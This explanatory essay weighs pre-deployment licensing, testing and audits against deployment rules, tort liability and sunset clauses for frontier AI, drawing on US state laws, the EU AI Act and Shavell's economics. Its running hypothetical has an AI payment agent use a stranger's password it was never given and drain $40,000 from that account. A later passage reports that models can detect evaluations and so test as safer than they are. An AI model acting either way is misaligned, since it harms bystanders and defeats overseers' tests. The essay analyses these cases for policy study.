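# Sunset clauses and deployment-based liability as alternatives to pre-deployment regulation of frontier AI

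## Rules before release, rules at deployment and liability after harm

Pre-deployment regulation of artificial intelligence requires a company to meet legal duties before it releases a model, such as obtaining a licence, running a prescribed test or submitting to an audit. It mainly targets frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Critics of this approach have proposed alternatives. A deployment-based rule applies when somebody uses a model in a product or service, regardless of who trained it. Liability applies after someone has suffered harm and asks a court to make the responsible party pay. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and can be added to any of the other designs.

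Lawyers classify such rules as ex ante, which apply before harm occurs, or ex post, which apply after it. Ex ante rules can govern the deployment of a model as well as its development. For example, a rule that a person must confirm every payment an AI program makes is ex ante, but it doesn't restrict which models a developer can release. Someone who opposes licences for new models can therefore support a good deal of ex ante regulation.

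### Models, developers, deployers and users

A law that singles out frontier models needs a test for identifying them, and legislatures have mostly chosen computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, applied its reporting duties to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, pending criteria from the Commerce Department. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that such a threshold is attractive because a company can estimate the figure before training begins and a regulator can check it. But computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms may yield a dangerous model below the threshold.

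California, New York and Illinois have all kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and they reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and lets the European Commission designate models below it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These counts rely on outside estimates of the computation used to train each model.

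The company that trains a model is its developer (the EU's AI Act uses the word "provider"). A deployer uses the model in a product or service, and a user gives that product instructions. One company may be both developer and deployer, as Anthropic is when it offers its Claude models to the public as a chatbot. Often the roles are separate. For example, a software firm may rent access to another company's model, build a tool for accountants on it, and sell the tool to people who have never dealt with the developer. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone with enough hardware can become a deployer without the developer's knowledge. Who bears a legal duty matters as much as how strict the duty is. California's and New York's frontier AI statutes bind only developers.

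### From published plans to licences

The lightest form of pre-deployment rule requires a developer to publish its own plan for managing severe risks. California's SB 53, the first American state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, takes this approach. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers must publish a governance framework and transparency reports, and the law also sets up critical safety incident reporting and protects whistleblowers. The developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what precautions to take. The state does not approve the plan, but it can act against a developer that fails to follow it.

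Mandatory testing goes further by requiring developers to gather information about their models. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They may do the evaluation themselves. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply in more detail. Developers who sign it agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they can't find a qualified expert. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry replied that the Code went beyond the Act.

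Illinois is the only state to have enacted an outside audit requirement for frontier AI. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the statute and whether its internal controls are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Penalties run to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. The auditor examines the company's conduct rather than testing a particular model, and has no power to delay a release. Even so, such requirements have been hard to pass. New York's bill originally included a duty to use third parties, but it was removed before signature. California's legislators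 added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text.

A licence or approval requirement is the heaviest form of pre-release rule because an agency decides whether the developer can release the model, as a medicines regulator does for a new drug. Lighter rules let a developer release a model when it chooses, once it has done the paperwork. No American state and no EU law requires a licence to release a frontier model, but the idea has had prominent supporters. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and in spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke of a process under which models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

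### Liability after harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. In the United States it is largely state law, developed by judges case by case, while in most EU countries a civil code supplies the general rules. Negligence, the most familiar kind of tort claim, has four elements in American law. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The breach must have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened otherwise and was not too remote or freakish a consequence. The harm must also be of a kind for which courts award money. A cyclist hit by a driver who was reading messages can meet all four requirements. If the driver's well-maintained brakes had instead failed without warning, the claim against the driver would probably fail because the driver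 had not breached the duty of care.

Strict liability removes the question of breach. A company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall if the blast cracked it, however careful the company was. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from a defective product. A product is defective if it left the factory different from its design, if its design was unsafe, or if it came without adequate warnings. Many American courts judge a design by whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, so liability for design defects can be close to negligence, even though lawyers often describe product liability as strict.

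Tort law has two main aims, compensation and deterrence. Compensation moves the cost of an accident from the victim to the party responsible for it. Deterrence is meant to prevent future accidents. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and can look for the cheapest precaution without waiting for a regulator to prescribe one. Other policies may serve only one of these aims. A fine that goes to the treasury may deter harm but compensates nobody, and a public fund for victims may compensate them without deterring harm.

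### One accident under each design

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, and a bookkeeping company uses it to build an AI agent, a program in which the model carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A shopkeeper who subscribes to the service tells the agent to pay an overdue invoice, but the shop's account is short of funds. The agent finds a stranger's banking password in an old email attachment, logs in, and sends the stranger's entire balance of $40,000 to the account on the invoice. The invoice is forged, and the money is gone by the time anyone checks. What each party was required to do, and when, depends on how the law is designed.

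| Design | Before the model's release | When the bookkeeping company launches the agent | After the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Developer publishes its plan for severe risks | No duty | Developer reports the incident if it is grave enough |
| Mandatory testing | Developer tests the model and reduces the risks it finds | No duty | Regulator can ask whether the tests were adequate |
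| Outside audit | Developer prepares records and controls for the auditor | No duty | Auditor's next report notes any breach of the statute |
| Licence | Agency approves or refuses the model, perhaps on conditions | Company observes any conditions that extend to it | Agency can suspend the licence |
| Deployment-based rule | No duty | Company installs the required safeguard, such as human confirmation of payments | Regulator or victim pursues the company if the safeguard was missing |
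| Negligence | Developer takes reasonable care | Company takes reasonable care | Stranger sues and must prove carelessness |
| Strict liability | No prescribed step | No prescribed step | Stranger sues and must prove causation and loss |
| Product liability | Developer avoids defects, if the law treats the model as a product | Company avoids defects in the agent | Stranger sues and must prove a defect |

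The American frontier statutes would do little for this victim. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI system that, without meaningful human oversight, does what would be theft if a human did it. But the definition also requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The $40,000 loss involves the right kind of conduct but is far too small to qualify. The victim also could not sue under the statute, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A licence might have helped if the agency, while examining a general-purpose model, had considered payment software and attached a suitable condition. The deployment-based rule can address this risk more easily because, by the time the bookkeeping company launches its agent, it is clear that the agent will move money.

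The stranger must choose whom to sue for negligence. The agent cannot be a defendant because it has no legal personality and no assets. The case against the bookkeeping company is fairly direct, because the company let software make payments without a person confirming them. To win against the developer, the stranger might have to show that a careful developer would have tested whether the model uses passwords nobody gave it. The developer would answer that the deployer designed the payment function, that the shopkeeper failed to check the invoice, and that a forger took the money. Under strict liability, the stranger would not have to prove a lack of care but would still have to prove causation.

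Money drained from a stranger's bank account is also hard to recover through negligence or product liability claims, because the loss is purely financial. American courts often refuse negligence claims between strangers for such losses, with exceptions that vary by state, and product liability in both America and Europe centres on injury to people and damage to property. In practice the stranger may look first to the bank, which consumer payment law often obliges to refund an unauthorised transfer. The bank would then have a motive to pursue the companies.

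### Pre-deployment law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest regime in force. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act set 2 August 2025 as the start date for these duties and 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers for breaching them. It gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

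American state law on frontier AI took its present shape after California's SB 1047 failed. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have placed obligations on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and required that models could be shut down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law built around the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones proved as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as much narrower, relying on transparency to ensure safety. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, the date that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave when Newsom signed it.

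New York also made its RAISE Act less demanding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and substituted one closer to California's. The new article and the Illinois statute both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois framework and audit duties start a year later. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in operation.

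The federal government has opposed these state laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt (override) them with a light national framework. Members of Congress have drafted federal rules, including the FRONTIER Act and a Senate draft, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026.

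The administration's conduct has been less consistent than its policy papers. In April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House briefly considered mandatory review before release, but the executive order it issued in June lets developers choose whether to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

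Then, on 12 June, the government used its existing powers under export-control law to issue a directive barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut both models off for all customers. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a method of getting round Fable's safeguards. It argued that the weaknesses were minor, that rival models could find them too, and that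 applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. Anthropic also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process with clear and fair rules.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the terms require Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, and that the department may reimpose the controls if the company falls short. The directive resembled a product recall rather than a pre-deployment rule, since Fable 5 was already on the market, but it was imposed before any harm that Anthropic knew of. During the same weeks, OpenAI was limiting its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, which had an effect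 close to that of an approval requirement, with no statute behind it.

The most recent step is again voluntary. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to keep those systems from hacking into others (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The text contained no dates, but the White House published some in early December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form a safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards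 for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have not accepted a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

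## The argument that rules written before release cannot foresee uses

Critics of licences and mandatory tests often object that such rules come too early. Whoever writes a rule before release must guess what people will do with the model, and will often guess wrong. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes this case against technology-specific legislation of every kind, from printing licences to AI statutes. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, apply it to AI bills in particular. Both writers are American legal scholars. Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

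1. A general-purpose model has uses that nobody can list in advance.
2. Lawmakers know less about the model and its uses than developers and users do.
3. Statutes are hard to change once a legislature has passed them.
4. A mistaken early rule costs more than a late one.
5. The law should therefore wait for real harms and let courts judge them under rules that already exist.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about how harmful early mistakes are. Someone could accept all the earlier claims and still want an early rule if waiting might lead to deaths.

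### Uses nobody can list

Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, starts from two imaginary laws. One makes artists liable for any harm from works that other people derive from theirs. The other makes a carmaker liable for failing to foresee that a buyer might use the car to drive a suicide bomber into a crowded market. Under such laws, artists would release very little, and carmakers would sell only to buyers they could control by contract. Howell contends that California's failed SB 1047 and the EU AI Act put AI developers in much the same position, because developers are expected to anticipate risks and monitor use. Open-source developers cannot do this because they don't control what others build with their work.

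The car is a less helpful example than Howell supposes, because a manufacturer can test the brakes without knowing what journeys its customers will make. Tests for dangerous capabilities similarly measure what a model can do, so a company can run them without predicting who will do it, where or why. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, gives several examples from AI companies' own publications. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that some of its biology evaluations showed its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for assistance with serious cyberattacks.

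Testing still takes some foresight, because somebody has to think of a capability before anyone can test for it. A test before release would have helped with the bookkeeping agent that emptied a stranger's bank account only if the tester had wondered whether the model would use a password it found. Bommasani and colleagues also describe current evaluation methods as nascent and ad hoc, and report evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test may understate the danger.

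Lawmakers can cover some unlisted harms by defining them by their results. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, like those for aircraft incidents and reactions to vaccines. A regulator can require reports of any event that causes material harm to life, property or finances without naming the cause beforehand. They also advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that trivial reports don't obscure useful ones, but regulators would then still have to list some harms in advance. They add that compliance can be poor even where reporting is compulsory.

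Nobody can list all of a model's uses before release, which is a reason to oppose rules that depend on such a list. It is a much weaker reason to oppose tests for a few severe capabilities that experts have already identified, such as help with biological weapons.

### What lawmakers can know

Dickinson bases his claim about lawmakers' ignorance on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a society depends on exists only in fragments scattered among different people. To regulate self-driving cars well, in Dickinson's example, a legislature would need to understand sensors and machine learning, which it could perhaps learn about from experts. But it would also need to know how drivers behave in each town, how much risk each person will accept, and how each would trade safety against convenience. Much of this knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. Dickinson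 says he had no idea how much fire insurance he wanted for his new house until he had to buy some. Better data and better AI would not remove the difficulty.

He then applies the point to laws against AI-generated political fakes. These laws may protect some voters from deception, but they may also deter someone from making a parody that would have persuaded others. Legislatures have passed them even though nobody knows which effect is larger.

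Lawmakers who know little about a technology also come to depend on the companies they mean to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. Large companies could more easily afford to comply than small ones. Dickinson grants that the Act meaningfully expanded users' rights, so it is not a clear example of a law ruined by acting early.

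Hayek's own distinction between scientific facts and personal circumstances also limits where his argument applies. Whether a model can guide a novice through the production of a known pathogen is a scientific question. A regulator may get the answer wrong, but it can see why the answer matters without surveying millions of people's preferences. Hayek's problem is much more serious for a rule on political parody, where small benefits and small harms fall on a great many people.

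Courts have limited knowledge too. A judge learns what the parties choose to present, and a jury may know nothing about machine learning. Dickinson warns against the "Nirvana Fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's name for comparing a flawed institution with an ideal one. The warning applies equally to comparing real legislatures with ideal courts. The economist Steven Shavell treats who knows more about a risk as one test for choosing between regulation and liability, and the answer may differ from risk to risk.

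Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept much of Dickinson's premise but reach a different conclusion. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that the risks are changing quickly and that developers are best placed to devise safety practices. They also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so self-regulation is not enough. They recommend that the law start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside parties closely oversee how each company carries them out. Specific rules, such as a prescribed testing protocol, should mostly come later, as regulators learn.

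Under this approach, the legislature has to specify a process for companies to follow but can leave many technical choices open. California's SB 53 already works partly this way, because it has companies write their own safety frameworks. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. Overseers also need enough expertise to tell a good plan from a bad one.

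*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Congress responded to exploding steamboats in 1838. It required inspections and "suitable" lifeboats, but let local judges appoint the inspectors and let the inspectors decide what was suitable. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Lindsey infers from the later acquittal of the ship's officers that an inspector had licensed the *Henry Clay*. Congress then specified boiler materials and pressure tests, and in 1871 it created a national inspection service. Dickinson and Frazier similarly expect AI audits to produce little but paperwork if governments don't pay for people who can evaluate them.

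Lawmakers' ignorance is a good reason for them not to write detailed technical rules. It is also a reason to make developers disclose what they know, which a legislature can require without understanding the models well.

### Statutes that outlast their facts

Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" before it banned books and required papal permission for new ones, and the English Crown licensed printers. In the 1950s, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime and the Senate held hearings, American publishers adopted a restrictive code to avoid government regulation.

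The elevator is his most detailed case. Courts dealt with early accidents under ordinary negligence law, which required builders to take reasonable care and did not accept following the industry's custom as a complete defence. Many state legislatures then prohibited anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

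Such rules persist because they are hard to repeal or revise, a problem lawyers call ossification. A repeal has to get through the same legislature as a new law, and American agencies must complete so many analyses and prepare for so many lawsuits that they hesitate to revise their own regulations. Dickinson thinks the problem is worst for precise rules. With a speed limit, drivers know exactly how fast they may drive, but somebody has to choose the number in advance. Under a standard such as "reasonable speed", a court decides afterwards, when it knows what happened.

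Dickinson's historical examples don't all support the argument equally well. The elevator laws came after people were using elevators, and he doesn't show that the laws slowed the technology or made it more dangerous. The comics code restricted speech, and the publishers wrote it themselves. Printing licences are the closest match to pre-deployment approval, although the authorities wanted them mainly to suppress dissent.

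The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, another of Dickinson's cases, is arguably evidence against his view. Congress passed it in 1986 against hackers who broke into government and financial systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The Act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and prosecutors and employers began to apply that phrase to people who had merely broken workplace computer policies. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about what it meant, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons. The trouble came from broad wording that courts had to interpret as technology changed, which is close to what Dickinson recommends.

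Lindsey gives an example that fits the foresight argument better. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead. Members had in mind steam engines that weighed twelve to fourteen tons and frightened horses. By the 1890s engineers were building cars of about one ton, but the same law applied to them. Parliament dropped the flag requirement and raised the limit to fourteen miles an hour only in 1896. Some commentators blame the law for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove this.

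Legislatures sometimes revise laws quickly. New York replaced the main text of its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, before it had taken effect. Congress rewrote its steamboat law twice in 33 years, but thousands of passengers had died by then. Statutes tend to go unrevised, but a legislature that expects to make mistakes can plan for this. Dickinson and Frazier suggest sunset clauses, sunrise clauses and compulsory reviews, although they doubt that politicians will use them.

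### Computing-power thresholds

The computing-power threshold is the clearest example in current AI law of a number somebody had to choose in advance. Legislators wanted to put heavy duties on the few largest models and spare the rest. Dickinson and Frazier object that many more models than intended have crossed such thresholds or soon will, so a law meant for exceptional models ends up applying to ordinary ones.

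They give no count. By May 2026, only three models on Epoch AI's list had crossed the American threshold, compared with around eighteen for the lower European one. The prediction may still come true. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the successor to a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would cross the American threshold in about twenty months.

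A threshold can also catch too few models. SB 1047 would have covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the cost of training with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At the 2029 price, a developer could use roughly 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations before spending $100 million. The bill would therefore have exempted larger and larger models as computing got cheaper.

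More efficient training causes a similar problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3 per cent of SB 1047's threshold, at a reported cost of $6.3 million. Lindsey notes that R1 nevertheless scored higher on one general benchmark than frontier models from a few months earlier.

The drafters of SB 1047 foresaw part of this. The bill would have let a state agency change the number of operations from 2027, but not the dollar figure. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, which would have dealt with efficient models, but legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, answered critics who worried about small, specialised and dangerous models by saying that no regulatory approach would reach those anyway.

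The revenue test in the newer state laws at least doesn't weaken as chips become cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues regard every threshold as an imperfect but necessary tool, and advise legislators to choose the measure that fits their purpose. Legislators worried about cyberattacks could use a model's score on tests of finding software flaws, while those worried about wide dependence on one model could count its users. Whichever measure they choose, the law should let officials replace it as well as update the threshold.

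The computing threshold is good evidence that technical rules age quickly. How much this matters depends on what the law requires of the developers it covers. A developer covered by mistake may only have the nuisance of publishing an unnecessary safety plan, but a licence requirement could keep its harmless model off the market.

### Letting courts judge new facts

Dickinson and Frazier would leave most of this work to the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Their main example is defamation. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025, alleging that its Llama model had falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. No person wrote the offending words in either case.

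Dickinson, drawing on the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that AI developers can be liable for defamation even though they do not compose their models' statements. Under defamation law, a defendant is liable for publishing a false and damaging statement if it was at fault, which usually means at least negligent. The law has never required that the defendant compose the statement. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be liable if it designed its model badly when a better design was available, or if it learned that the model was repeating a particular falsehood and failed to correct it. Neither rule depends on a legislature having foreseen chatbots.

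Dickinson and Frazier also value lawsuits because they bring out facts about how a product failed, and because private claimants sue over their own losses, whatever the government of the day thinks of the company.

Defamation is a favourable example, however. The victim knows who they are, the law already recognises the injury, and there is usually a record of the words. Accidents can be much harder. Dickinson imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The cause might be a programming mistake, poor training data, or an unexpected interaction between several systems. He says that courts could leave the loss with the victim, impose strict liability, or presume that the company was careless unless it proves otherwise, but he declines to choose. That flexibility is useful to a court, but a company deciding today how much to spend on safety would like to know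 which rule it will face.

Liability also depends on foresight. A negligence claim generally succeeds only if a reasonable person could have foreseen harm of that kind. Howell's artist and carmaker both fear damages, so her examples count against liability at least as much as against regulation. If nobody can foresee how people will use a model, its developer can't estimate the damages it may have to pay, include them in its price, or choose precautions to match. Strict liability would still entitle victims to compensation, but it can't lead anyone to guard against an accident nobody has imagined.

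Courts have an advantage over legislatures here because a judge considers one accident after it has happened, while a legislature has to think about every model and every use at once. If a developer foresees a danger that legislators missed, the prospect of a lawsuit also gives it a reason to act. The foresight argument therefore weakens liability less than it weakens detailed rules, but its supporters still have to apply it to both. Some critics prefer to regulate particular uses, where there is less to foresee.

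### The cost of waiting

Dickinson and Frazier believe that policymakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute is in force, companies build their businesses around it, and some people make a living from compliance. A regulatory mistake in a large market can also spread to other places. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and it filled American homes with flame-retardant chemicals whose possible health effects people understood only later.

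Dickinson adds that the harm caused by caution is easy to miss. People blame a drug regulator for approving a medicine that turns out to be dangerous, but when it delays a medicine that would have saved lives, nobody can identify the patients who died without it.

Delay can do lasting damage too. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Dickinson and Frazier stress the first half of the dilemma. Bommasani and colleagues address both halves, quoting an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, early measures may prove useless, but "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could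 leave society unprepared".

The internet is their main historical example. Its designers built the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were already writing about security weaknesses in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and won, so existing law held a person responsible for real harm, as Dickinson asks. But the weaknesses in the network remained, and became harder to fix as businesses and households went online.

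Courts can take decades to bring out the facts, as they did with tobacco. Studies in the 1950s gave strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm while they publicly cast doubt on it. Litigation eventually exposed this, but the main settlement with the states came only in 1998. Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies need not have the same motives. Like Dickinson, they chose their examples to make a point, and the tobacco case is mainly about concealment. Still, it is hard to argue that waiting four decades was the less harmful mistake.

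Even Dickinson's history of printing contains a reason for acting early. The Crown turned to licensing because, by the time officials found a seditious pamphlet, copies had spread too widely for punishment to stop them. The Crown was wrong to want to suppress the pamphlets, but it was right that punishment after publication doesn't remove the copies. A developer likewise can't recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them.

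The claim that early mistakes do more harm than late ones therefore fails as a general rule. It is reasonable where a court can repair most of the damage, as it often can after a false statement about a named person, but not for a biological attack, which no award of damages could undo. Dickinson and Frazier come close to conceding this when they accept narrow, temporary statutes for new and systemic risks. The other premises are partly true: nobody can list all of a model's uses, lawmakers usually know less than developers, and statutes are slow to change. Together they make a strong case against detailed, permanent rules based on predictions of how people will use a model, but a fairly weak one against testing for a few extreme dangers or making developers report what they find.

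## What economics says about liability and safety regulation

Economists compare liability and safety regulation by their total cost to society, which includes the harm from accidents and the money companies spend on preventing them. A precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents raises this total, as does an accident that would have cost less to prevent than the harm it caused. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that four factors determine which approach works better: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

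### A numerical example

Suppose a company's product has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that would do $100 million of harm. If the company spends $4 million on care, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, falls from $10 million to $5 million. After subtracting the $4 million spent on care, society gains $1 million.

Suppose a precaution costs 4 and lowers the probability of a harm of 100 by 5 percentage points. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take the precaution without being told to, because it saves 5 in expected damages. But a company with only 60 in assets can't lose more than 60, so the precaution saves it only 3 and it won't take it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A company that can pay in full may also skip the precaution if its victims sue only 70 per cent of the time, because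 the expected saving is then 3.5.

A regulator could order every company to spend the 4 on care, which would work on the first company whatever its assets. But a second company may make a safer product, so that the same care lowers its chance of an accident by only 2 percentage points. The care then costs 4 and prevents expected harm of 2, so the rule wastes 2.

| Law | First company | Second company | Society's gain compared with no law |
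|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Takes care (+1) | Doesn't (0) | +1 |
| Liability, but assets of only 60 | Doesn't (0) | Doesn't (0) | 0 |
| Liability, but victims sue 70% of the time | Doesn't (0) | Doesn't (0) | 0 |
| Uniform rule | Takes care (+1) | Takes care (−2) | −1 |

With one company of each kind, the uniform rule does worse than a liability system that has stopped working. It does better only if more than two-thirds of companies resemble the first one.

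The answer changes if the accident would do harm of 10,000. Care then prevents expected harm of 500 at the first company and 200 at the second, so a rule that makes both spend 4 wastes nothing. A company with 60 in assets still reduces its expected liability by only 3 when it takes care, which is less than the 4 it would spend. When the possible harm is very large, the crudeness of a rule matters less and a company's inability to pay matters more.

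### Which way the determinants point for frontier AI

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of someone chopping down a backyard tree, who knows better than any agency whether it might hit the neighbour's garage. If it does, the neighbour will know whom to blame, and whoever cut it down can usually pay for the damage, so the law leaves such accidents mainly to tort. The collapse of a dam could cost far more than its owner has, so the law regulates dams in addition to holding their owners liable. Shavell thinks actual legal systems follow this logic only very approximately, since interest groups also influence them.

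Frontier developers know more than the government about most of the risks their models create, which favours liability. They trained the models, can often see how customers use them, and know what a safeguard would cost. The exception is a risk that developers lack the knowledge to assess, such as one that depends on classified information about which steps in making a weapon an amateur would find hardest. Shavell makes a similar exception for some health and environmental risks, which an agency's specialists may understand better than the companies do.

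Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. A large developer could easily cover the $40,000 that the bookkeeping agent took from a stranger's account. But a developer just over the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold could cause a property loss worth two years of its revenue before Illinois would count the loss as catastrophic. Ability to pay therefore favours liability for ordinary harms and regulation for catastrophic ones, although compulsory insurance and similar remedies can reduce the shortfall. Many deployers are much smaller than developers and would run out of money sooner.

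Victims may not sue because they can't trace the harm to its source, because it appears only years later, or because each of them has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. All three problems can arise with AI. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice may never find out which model produced the voice, and if the caller ran published weights on a private computer, no company will have a record. The possibility that those responsible will escape a lawsuit therefore strengthens the case for regulation of fraud and other diffuse harms, especially as courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. It matters less for a car crash or a false statement about a named person.

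Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to check safe and dangerous companies alike. The advantage is small for frontier developers, because there are so few of them to inspect and one lawsuit about why a model behaved as it did could require a great deal of expert evidence. Inspecting every business that deploys a model would cost much more than inspecting the developers.

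A biological attack carried out with a model's help would thus resemble a dam collapse in many ways. The theft by the bookkeeping agent is closer to the fallen tree, except that the stranger would find it harder to identify who was to blame.

### Using liability and regulation together

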